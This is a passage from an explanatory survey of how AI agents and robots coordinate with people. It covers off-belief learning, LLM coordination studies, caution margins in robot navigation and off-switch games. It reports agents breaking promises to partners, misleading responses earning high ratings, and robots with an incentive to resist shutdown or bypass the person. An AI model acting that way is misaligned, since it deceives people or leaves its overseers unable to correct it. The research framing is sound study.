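An off-belief agent reaches this answer by working backwards from Bob's choice. If Alice acted at random, she would light the bulb as often for a cat as for a dog, so the light leaves Bob's estimate at 50–50. Guessing would give him 0 on average, so he does better to bail out for 0.5. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from signalling, 1 from bailing out and 5 from removing the barrier.

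The light is sometimes the right choice, though. If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability *q*, and he always guesses, then signalling is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This is more than 5 only when *q* is above 0.75. An agent should use a signal when it has good evidence that its partner will understand it.

The agent benefits from treating past and future moves differently. An agent that trains with a random partner also ignores codes, but it expects Bob to guess at random even after he has seen the animal, so it bails out for 1 point. In ten training runs of each method, agents trained with a random partner did this. Self-play agents scored +10 with about half of their possible partners and −10 with the rest, and off-belief agents scored 5 with all of theirs.

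Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and *T*, only one policy π₁ satisfies these steps. In theory, separately trained agents therefore end up playing the same way, and nobody needs to list the game's symmetries. But the proof covers only games in which players take turns. When both players choose at once, there is no earlier move to reinterpret, and in a one-step game off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can put the moves in order and hide the first from the second player, but this doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first picked among all ten levers at random, so each of the nine identical levers is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09. Both players then spread their choices over the nine, and their average score is again 0.11. Two people who meet in a corridor also move at the same time, so this limit applies to some ordinary encounters.

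Ignoring every implication of a partner's moves is wasteful in a long game, so Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure. The policy from the first round becomes the reference policy for the second, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that earlier moves came from a sensible player who used only grounded information. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, it infers that the partner probably knows something. The average Hanabi scores show how much this adds:

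| Training method | With its own copy | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 |

At level 1, two players can score almost 21 out of 25 points without any conventions. Higher levels bring conventions back, but each convention follows from the level below, so separate training runs mostly arrive at the same ones. Off-belief agents at every level also scored higher than other-play agents when paired with a model trained to imitate human players.

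### Language models that invent a natural code

Agents built on language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people coordinate, so we might expect them to see that no shared code exists in Cat and Dog. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. Some agents read a description of the game and chose their own moves. Others wrote a program to play both roles, and the researchers paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. The instructions explained the test and told the agents to aim for a high score with separately developed partners.

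In Cat and Dog, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat. In one failed game, playing Alice, it wrote that neither code was better and that removing the wall was very safe, but it chose the light because 10 was "much better". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "on" for dog and didn't consider bailing out.

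The programs failed in a similar way. They averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with another program written by the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program written by a different model. Many relied on an ordering of the words, but not the same one. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant cat. Others read "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so an unlit bulb meant cat. Alphabetical order isn't safe either, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

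Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. Coordination got worse, even though a model with a stable idea of the natural code could now have used it to score 10. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it acted as if it had a code to share with Bob, but it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

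Newer models do not reliably avoid this problem. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall when playing Alice, at different settings for how much they reason before acting.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped these models, especially Claude Opus 5, but it lowered the average score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention. General ability is a poor guide to how well a model avoids such conventions. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-14B, a small model, nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking just turned on the light.

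Letting agents talk doesn't guarantee coordination either. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could message each other at any time. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. Messaging reduced clashes between the agents' edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents broke promises, left direct questions unanswered, and were often wrong about their partner's plans.

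### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose a simple remedy for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general principles that separate developers could all add to their agents' instructions. Their version tells an agent to avoid actions that rely on a signalling code that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. This is close to other-play written in plain English, and the agent has to spot the symmetries itself.

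The principles worked completely in Cat and Dog. The researchers had every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 play five games. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the principles, but every pairing scored exactly 5 with them. Worked examples of good coordination from three other games were much less effective, and some pairings still averaged −1.

The principles can also make agents too careful. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, players can use the early rounds to establish a code and then score 10 in each later round. Playing with its own copy, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 without the principles and 50 with them, because it gave up points for the safe option in every round. GPT-5.2 fell from 83 to 50. Playing safe makes more sense with strangers, since programs written by different models averaged only 25 in this game, but a good partner would still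 have switched to a code once one had formed. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness, because it treats earlier moves as random and so ignores any code they established.

Some tasks also require players to divide roles arbitrarily. In another game, two players must cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one has to wait. With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score rose from −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing. But the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues cite a similar deadlock on a real road, where two Waymo driverless cars each tried to let the other through a narrow gap.

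The researchers also had a language model write and refine principles using test scores from two of the games. The resulting version was about a third as long as their own. Under it, agents should prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This allows a signal that most partners would understand, so it seems better suited to people than a ban on arbitrary codes. The model's version also raised Grok 4.1 Fast's scores more than the researchers' did, though neither helped in a small form of Hanabi.

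### Partners who do not follow the rule

All these methods face an obvious objection. They work best when both sides use them, and a person has not agreed to use anything.

In the lever game, suppose a person picks the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The odd lever then earns the agent 0.9*p* on average, and any other lever earns (1 − *p*)/9. The odd lever is better whenever *p* is above about 0.11, which is barely more than the 0.10 expected from someone who picks among all ten at random. So a slight attraction to the odd lever is enough, even if the person doesn't follow the rule. But if half of all people picked the leftmost lever, the agent would do better to pick it too. Other-play can never learn this, because it treats position as a meaningless label.

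People do use such labels. Game theorists call an option that stands out to both players a focal point, and they disagree about how people find one. According to *cognitive hierarchy theory*, people choose the option they expect others to be drawn to without thinking. According to *team reasoning*, they look for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, which is close to the reasoning behind other-play. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments comparing the theories, and each theory was better supported in one of them. People therefore seem to reason somewhat like an other-play agent in some games but not in others. They also don't always choose the odd one out. Asked to match a stranger's choice among Franklin Pierce, James Buchanan and the Chinese city of Tianjin, most people choose Tianjin, but few do when the presidents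 are Abraham Lincoln and George Washington.

In Cat and Dog, the objection has more force when the agent plays Bob than when it plays Alice. If the agent plays Alice and removes the barrier, Bob only has to look, which requires no theory of coordination. But suppose the agent plays Bob, and 90% of people would turn the light on for a dog and leave it off for a cat. Reading the light that way would earn 8 points on average, but a level 1 off-belief agent would treat it as noise and bail out for 0.5. Grounded play makes the agent easy to understand, but it can also stop the agent from understanding a person who communicates in an ordinary human way.

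Tests with people give other-play mixed support. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = .004). The researchers had picked a strong self-play agent, which averaged about 21 points with separately trained agents of the same design. It still did badly with people, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee a good score with humans.

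Other-play did worse in a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played Hanabi with two of eight agents, four games per agent, without knowing which agents they had. They then rated each agent on teamwork, including whether they trusted it and understood its intentions. The other-play agent got low ratings, although it had the best average score with unfamiliar AI partners. Off-belief agents got some of the highest ratings. Participants even rated them above an agent with hand-written rules based on common human conventions, which suggests that people can value clear play more than familiar conventions.

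Siu and colleagues also tested whether an agent's scores with other AI agents (cross-play scores) predicted these ratings. After excluding an agent that moved at random, they found that the ratings correlated weakly with scores with agents trained by the same method (*r* = 0.23) and hardly at all with scores with other kinds of agents (*r* = 0.05). These figures are rough because the study included only a few agents, but they count against the common practice of using cross-play scores to choose agents that will work with people.

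It is less clear why people disliked the other-play agent. Participants could press a button to flag a questionable move. Of the card plays they flagged, 43% involved a card that the agent should have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues suggest that such blunders may explain the low ratings. But in games between AI agents, the other-play agent made them only slightly more often than the off-belief agents did, at a rate of 1.2% against 0.8% to 1.0%. It seems at least as likely that people found the off-belief agents' hints easier to follow.

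So an agent can work well with people who don't know its rule, provided that its actions make sense without the rule. Conventions that people *do* share are harder to handle. On an empty, symmetrical road, driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good, and other-play would treat them as interchangeable even in a country where everyone keeps right. Language models have some advantage here because they learn from human writing. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one player shows a card to hint at which of the partner's cards is the target. The agents that chose their own moves matched human scores and used the same kinds of hint as people. But a model can also be wrong about what is natural, as in the light bulb example. Developers need evidence of what people do to know which conventions are safe to use, and neither other-play nor off-belief learning provides any.

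## Keeping a margin of caution when predictions fail

An agent with good evidence about what people usually do will sometimes meet someone who does something else. A pedestrian turns back for a dropped glove, or a driver who seemed about to stop rolls past the line. If the agent always fully commits to its best guess, some of these surprises will end badly. To protect against this, the agent keeps a caution margin. It compares its predictions with what the person does and leaves more room when the two don't match.

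Most of this work comes from robotics, where a wrong prediction can cause a collision instead of a late soup.

### Measuring how badly the model is doing

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a standard model of human choice, in which people are *noisily rational*. Each action *u* has a value *Q*(*u*), which measures how well it serves the goal that the model attributes to the person. The model predicts that

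P(*u*) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*u*))

To get probabilities, the robot divides each exp(β · *Q*(*u*)) by their sum over all available actions. In the main example, a person walks to a known spot in a room, and *Q*(*u*) is minus the length of the walk if it begins with step *u*. A step straight towards the spot therefore has the highest value.

The number β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very high β the person almost always picks the best one. Researchers usually call β a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues call it *model confidence*. They do so because a person can look irrational when the robot's model is at fault, as when someone walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't see. The robot estimates β from how the person moves.

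The robot considers about ten candidate values of β and holds a belief *b*(β) in each, meaning the probability that it is the right one. After each action, it updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule:

new *b*(β) = P(*u* | β) · *b*(β) / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

Here is a small example with three actions and two candidates.

| Action | *Q* | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0.1 |
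|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 0 | 95.0% | 36.7% |
| Somewhat off course | −1 | 4.7% | 33.2% |
| Well off course | −2 | 0.2% | 30.1% |

Suppose the robot begins with a 90% belief in β = 3, and the person steps somewhat off course. The two products are 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043 and 0.1 × 0.332 = 0.033, so the belief in β = 3 falls to about 56%. A second step of the same kind cuts it to about 15%. Together, the two steps raise the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will next go well off course from 3% to 25%.

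Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls. In this example, each off-course step divides the odds in favour of β = 3 by about 7, while each straight step multiplies them by only about 2.6, so the person needs four or five straight steps to undo two off-course ones. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues also let the beliefs drift back towards equality, as TALENTS does with its weights for types of partner.

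If the robot is also unsure where the person is going, it holds a joint belief over possible destinations and values of β. This addresses the weakness in TALENTS, which can't detect when none of its types fits. Suppose ten actions are possible and the best type assigned only a 2% probability to what the person just did. A candidate with β near zero assigns about 10% to every action, so it becomes more probable, and the robot stops relying on any of its types.

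### Turning low confidence into distance

The robot then looks for the cheapest path, counting distance and time, that satisfies

P(collision at any moment between now and time *T*) ≤ P_th

Fisac and colleagues set the threshold P_th at 1%. When β is low, the predictions spread over more of the floor and more paths exceed the threshold, so the robot takes a wider route without anyone having to choose the margin in metres.

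In the three-action example, suppose the robot's path is safe unless the person goes well off course. The robot may take that path only if its belief in β = 3 is above about 97%. If the belief starts at 90%, it passes that threshold after the person takes two steps straight ahead. If the person first takes two steps off course, it then takes six steps straight ahead to pass the threshold.

A second margin covers the robot's own errors and doesn't depend on the person. The researchers calculate in advance how far the robot could stray from its planned path, for example because of wind, and the planner keeps that whole area clear.

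To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, as it crossed the same room. They compared the adaptive drone with two whose confidence was fixed, one high (β = 10) and one low (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a goal included in the drone's model, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill missing from the model, the adaptive drone generally kept further from them than either of the others and also arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person.

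Surprisingly, the drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one. A likely reason is that a low β means each step is nearly random, not that the person might go anywhere. Random steps mostly cancel out, so after nine of them a walker is typically only about three steps from the start, while someone walking straight to an unknown destination is nine steps away. Even the most cautious setting of this model can therefore underestimate how far a person with a purpose will go.

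A path can also pass the 1% threshold when its total risk is higher than 1%. Calculating the risk of a whole path takes too long, so the drone uses the highest risk at any single moment. If the risk is 0.8% at each of five moments, the path passes even though its total risk could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method tends to underestimate the risk, but reply that the drone keeps replanning and can change course as the danger grows. Like any probabilistic guarantee, the threshold also means little if the model's probabilities are wrong.

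### Drivers and erratic cars

People may keep a similar margin. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, looked for one in recordings of lane changes on American and German highways. They ran an existing prediction program on the surrounding cars and measured how far each car had strayed from its predicted position over the last fifth of a second. They then fitted two models of what the driver changing lanes was trying to achieve. Both included the usual concerns, such as speed and distance to other cars, but the second also treated a car as closer than it was if it had strayed from its predicted position.

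The second model's lane changes were closer to the real ones than the first model's in all seven sets of test recordings. Its error was 5.86% lower on average, with improvements from about 1% to 14%. In one recording, a car sped up to block the gap that a driver was moving into. The driver and the second model both held back, but the first model cut in.

This suggests that drivers keep away from erratic cars, though Samavi and colleagues point out that erratic driving was rare in the recordings and that adding almost any new factor might have improved the model's fit. The model also overreacted once, when the car ahead unexpectedly accelerated away. The human driver closed the gap, but the model kept its distance. A car speeding away is less likely to be hit, so a margin based on prediction error alone will sometimes be wider than it needs to be.

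### Planning for the worst a person could do

A stricter approach ignores probabilities and asks whether the robot could still escape if the person did the worst thing possible. For two cars, this means calculating

*V* = max over the robot's actions of min over the person's actions of the smallest gap between them

over the next few seconds. If *V* is zero or less, the person could force a collision whatever the robot does. Engineers call the set of all such situations a *backward reachable tube*. A safety monitor lets the ordinary planner drive until the car reaches the edge of this set, then takes over and steers away.

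This protects the car well, but the monitor interrupts constantly because it treats every other driver as an attacker. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) narrows the set of actions that the monitor guards against. Its model treats an encounter as a game in which the person either leads and expects the robot to adjust, or follows and adjusts to the robot. The robot estimates the person's role and β as it watches them. It then discards any course of action that the model gives a probability of 0.001 or less, and guards against the most extreme braking, acceleration and steering in the rest.

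If the person clearly intends to yield, few courses of action remain likely and the margin shrinks. If the person fits neither role, the confidence β falls, all the courses become about equally likely, and the margin grows back towards the full worst case. When confidence is low, the monitor allows for a person who keeps making the most dangerous choice within the limits, rather than assuming that the person moves at random.

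Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters at a roundabout with each of three kinds of driver. The table gives the number of time steps in which the monitor took control, averaged per encounter.

| Simulated driver | Full worst case | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it with mistakes | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot, as if distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |

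Neither method led to any collisions. The researchers then removed one part at a time. Without β, the robot relied on its model of the distracted driver and collided in 25% of encounters. With β but a model in which people ignore the robot, it had no collisions, but the monitor took over about as often as in the full worst case (24.7 steps), even with a cooperative driver. When that driver slowed down to let the robot in, the simpler model could not account for it, so confidence fell and the robot backed off. A robot can mistake courtesy for erratic driving if its model leaves out how the robot affects people.

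These simulated drivers were consistent, which made them easier to handle than many real ones. A driver who yields at first and then looks down at a phone would be more dangerous, because the robot would already have reduced its margin. The robot's confidence measures how well its model has predicted the driver so far, so it can't react until it detects something unexpected.

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) apply the idea to a neural network that predicts how other cars will move. The network outputs a bell curve for each driver's future steering and acceleration. They divide the curve's variance by a number, β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at the lowest value, 0.03, the curve is almost six times as wide. They then calculate everywhere the other car could go if its driver stayed within a central band of the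 curve.

In one simulation, the robot car approaches a junction at 21 metres per second, and a car in the far-right lane begins a U-turn across its path. The network predicts that this car will stay still or creep forward. With the confidence adjustment, the robot car detects the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stops there with moderate braking. Without it, the robot car detects the danger only 10 metres before the line. It needs about 22 metres to stop even at full braking, so it enters the junction and crashes.

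In a second simulation, a driver runs a stop sign while the neighbouring cars wait. The network predicts from their behaviour that this driver will wait too. The adjustment again gives the robot car time to stop, at 48 metres instead of 6. Nakamura and Bansal picked both cases because they expected the network to fail in them, and tuned the lowest β by hand to work well in both. The simulations therefore show how the method can help, but not how often it would.

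All these methods have to recalculate predictions faster than people move. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier demonstrations of the β method used slow robots and at most two people. Their version simulates 8,192 possible walkers. For each walker, the program samples a destination and a β from the robot's current probability estimates, then simulates a series of noisy steps. The walkers' final positions form the prediction. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, so the robot can update its prediction for one person about 125 times a second. That is 300 times faster than a plain version of the program on an ordinary processor, and about 29 times faster than an optimised version.

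### Rules fixed in advance

Developers can also decide beforehand which human behaviour a robot must be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driverless-car company Mobileye, proposed a scheme for this, called *responsibility-sensitive safety*, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no car can protect itself against everything other drivers could physically do, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one swerves into it. The scheme therefore requires a car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It has rules for following, changing lanes, giving way and driving where the view is blocked.

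The following rule gives a minimum distance to the car in front:

*d* = *v*_r · ρ + ½ · *a* · ρ² + (*v*_r + *a* · ρ)² / (2 · *b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2 · *b*_max)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*_r and *v*_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably could, at *b*_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, accelerating at *a* during that time in the worst case, and then brakes at *b*_min or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

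Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The two-second rule would give 40 metres. If the developer assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 6, the minimum distance falls to about 48 metres. If the developer instead requires the rear car to brake at 6 or harder, it falls to about 36.

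So the result depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an international engineering body, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include for a set of common driving scenarios, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two developers can both follow the standard and have their cars keep quite different distances.

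Unlike model confidence, a fixed rule protects the car before anything odd has happened. In the three-action example, the robot still gave its original model a 56% probability after the first odd step, while a car with a safe following distance has room to respond the first time the driver ahead brakes hard. Anyone can also check afterwards whether the car kept its distance. But with the same numbers, a fixed rule leaves the same distance behind a driver who is weaving between lanes as behind a steady one. It seems sensible to use both, with the fixed distance as a minimum and extra room for people the model predicts poorly.

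### The freezing robot problem

The main objection to caution margins is that they can keep a robot from making progress through a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

Someone who walks at one metre per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 square metres after two seconds. If an agent avoids everywhere a person might be, two such people could be enough to rule out most of a 20-square-metre room.

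In 2026, Lu and colleagues had a robot share a room of about 52 square metres with up to five people. The predictions covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious, even though its planner penalised a path only when the collision risk reached 10%, ten times the drone's threshold. The researchers then assumed that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast, which freed up space but left the robot less protected against a person who did. They also observed near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

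Better predictions would shrink the circles but would not solve the problem. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. If it must stay half a metre from everyone, for example, it cannot pass through an 80-centimetre gap between two people.

People get through gaps in a crowd because they expect others to move. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) gives examples from recorded crowds: one pedestrian keeps up speed towards a space that is about to open, another slows down to let someone pass, and two others step around people coming the other way. A robot misses this cooperation if it predicts each person's movement separately and ignores its own presence.

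### Counting on people to make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The planner first works out how likely each path is on its own. It then multiplies these probabilities by a factor for each pair and each moment, which Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give as

1 − α · exp(−*d* / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the size of the safety margin and α its strength. The factor is small when two paths come close, so the most probable combination of paths is one in which everyone shifts a little. The robot follows its own path in that combination and relies on people to follow theirs.

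Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other.

| Method | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
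| Expects people to make room | 89 | 28% |
| Expects people to make room and predicts their destinations | 108 | 19% |

The difference between 63% and 19% overstates the benefit, because the third method had more of its runs in sparse crowds. Its results at each density imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the first method, which is still a large improvement at about half the first method's rate. The operator also walked near the robot in every run and probably affected how people behaved, but this applied to all the methods.

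The planner that predicted people separately was more dangerous because it tried to avoid them. It found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. A fourth planner drove straight ahead at the fastest speed it calculated to be safe. It never had an unsafe run, but it stopped completely above 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues note that people also find a stationary robot hard to interpret, since it might be waiting for them or switched off. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the planner that predicted people separately and the cooperative planners all consistently failed.

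Not everyone makes room, though. When the cooperative robot was blocked, it turned on the spot to look for a way out. One diner noticed this and kept moving to stay in front of it, much like the players who blocked the agent in the 2019 kitchen experiment.

Developers can also overestimate how far people will adapt. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) examined two methods, an earlier version of Trautman's approach and one trained by reinforcement learning. Neither had caused collisions among simulated pedestrians, but each was unsafe in 17% of runs with recorded movements of real pedestrians. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference to the simulated pedestrians giving way too easily. However, recorded pedestrians can't step aside for a robot at all, so the true figure may well lie in between.

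This approach also conflicts more deeply with model confidence. Trautman and Patel treat the spread of a person's predicted paths as *flexibility*, or willingness to compromise, so their planner relies more on the person to give way when the spread is wider. For Fisac and colleagues, a wide spread means that the robot's model of the person is unreliable and the robot should stay away. Someone wandering along while reading a phone would produce a wide spread, and relying on them to give way would be dangerous because they are less likely than most people to notice the robot. The robot therefore needs other evidence to tell whether a person with a wide spread is accommodating or inattentive.

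Tian and colleagues' method uses some of that evidence by reducing the margin only while the other driver behaves like someone responding to the robot. This seems the best compromise so far, although they tested it with one simulated driver at a time.

A robot can also try to avoid the places where it would get stuck. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts which pedestrians are about to close in on it, marks the area they will occupy, and turns away early. The method doesn't assume that anyone will make room, and it reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. But Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that beyond a certain crowd density, a robot can hardly eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

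How much a robot should count on that cooperation depends on what happens if it is wrong. The straight-ahead planner in the cafeteria had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and could stop within half a second, so a robot like that can reasonably move towards a narrow gap and see whether people step aside. A car at 21 metres per second should rely on another driver yielding only with much stronger evidence. But too much caution also causes problems on the road, and Waymo has moved its cars away from very cautious driving. In 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, Tian and colleagues found that people often came closer than the study's narrowest margin would allow, so a car that kept to that margin would still be more cautious than the drivers around it.

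## Deferring to the person

A cautious agent still makes its own decision once it judges that it is safe to proceed. It could instead leave the decision to the person, who may know things about the situation or about what they want that the agent's model leaves out.

Deference can mean giving way to a person's movement, following an instruction, or leaving a judgement to the person. A kitchen robot gives way when it steps aside for someone carrying soup. It follows an instruction when it fetches onions someone asked for. It leaves the judgement to the person when it finds an unlabelled pot, says it is about to throw the contents out, and waits for an answer.

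Giving way requires the least knowledge of the person, since a slow robot only has to see someone coming and stop. But it settles only who goes first. Two parties that both give way can also end up waiting for each other, as the two Waymo cars did, and some people may take advantage of an agent that always yields. The agent can learn more about what the person wants from their instructions and judgements, and most of the theory is about these.

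### Helping with an unknown goal

An assistance game is a model of an agent that helps a person without knowing for certain what the person is trying to achieve. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a common-payoff game with the reward

R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, *a*_H and *a*_R are the person's and the agent's actions, and θ is the goal. The person knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible goal and learns more from what the person does. In the soup kitchens, by contrast, both cooks knew what earned points.

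Developers usually train AI assistants to produce responses that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a misleading response can also earn a high rating, and that an agent judged on one response at a time has little reason to ask questions. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so the agent gains nothing by misleading them about the result and benefits from finding out what they want.

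Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this framework to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*. The robot is unsure of *U* and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields *U*;
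- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it (*U*) or switches the robot off (0).

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting therefore yields the average of max(*U*, 0), while the better of the other two options yields max(average of *U*, 0). The first is never smaller, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains a little by waiting, because the person would stop it in the remaining 1% of cases.

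Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.4 on average and stopping yields 0. Deferring to a person who never errs yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring yields

0.6 · 2 · (1 − *e*) − 0.4 · 2 · *e* = 1.2 − 2*e*

This is more than 0.4 only while *e* is below 0.4.

The 0.4 is also the probability that the agent would be wrong if it acted alone. In general, if the action is good with probability *p*, acting yields 4*p* − 2 and deferring yields 2*p* − 2*e*, so deferring beats acting when *e* is below 1 − *p*, and it beats stopping when *e* is below *p*. With equal stakes on both sides, the agent should therefore defer when the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent's own best guess.

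A person's unpredictability can therefore be a reason to defer or a reason not to. An agent that doesn't know what the person wants has a *p* near 0.5 and should defer even to someone fairly unreliable. An agent that expects the person to make mistakes has less reason to defer. A person can be hard to predict without being wrong. In the example, a person who makes no mistakes approves the action 60% of the time, so the agent can barely forecast the answer, and that answer is worth 0.8 points to it. But the agent may find it hard to tell whether a choice it didn't expect came from an unfamiliar goal or from a mistake.

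### People who err, and people who lack information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

Adults are modeled as noisily rational, which means they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*U*)), if β has the same meaning as in the drone experiments. With β = 1, the person errs 12% of the time when 2 points are at stake and 45% of the time when 0.2 points are. An agent that is 60% sure of its action should therefore defer when 2 points are at stake and act alone when 0.2 points are. This matches the common view that an assistant shouldn't bother people with trifles, but the rule fails where the important decisions are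 also the ones people find hardest.

A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this works but makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They advise representing the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

The person may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent with a piece of code for deleting some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

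| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average score is 1 point. If the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. So bypassing the person can raise the average score even when the person reasons perfectly.

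The natural remedy is for the agent to tell the person which code it has, so that the person can approve only matching code, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. But in some games, giving the person more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages makes the best strategy less deferential.

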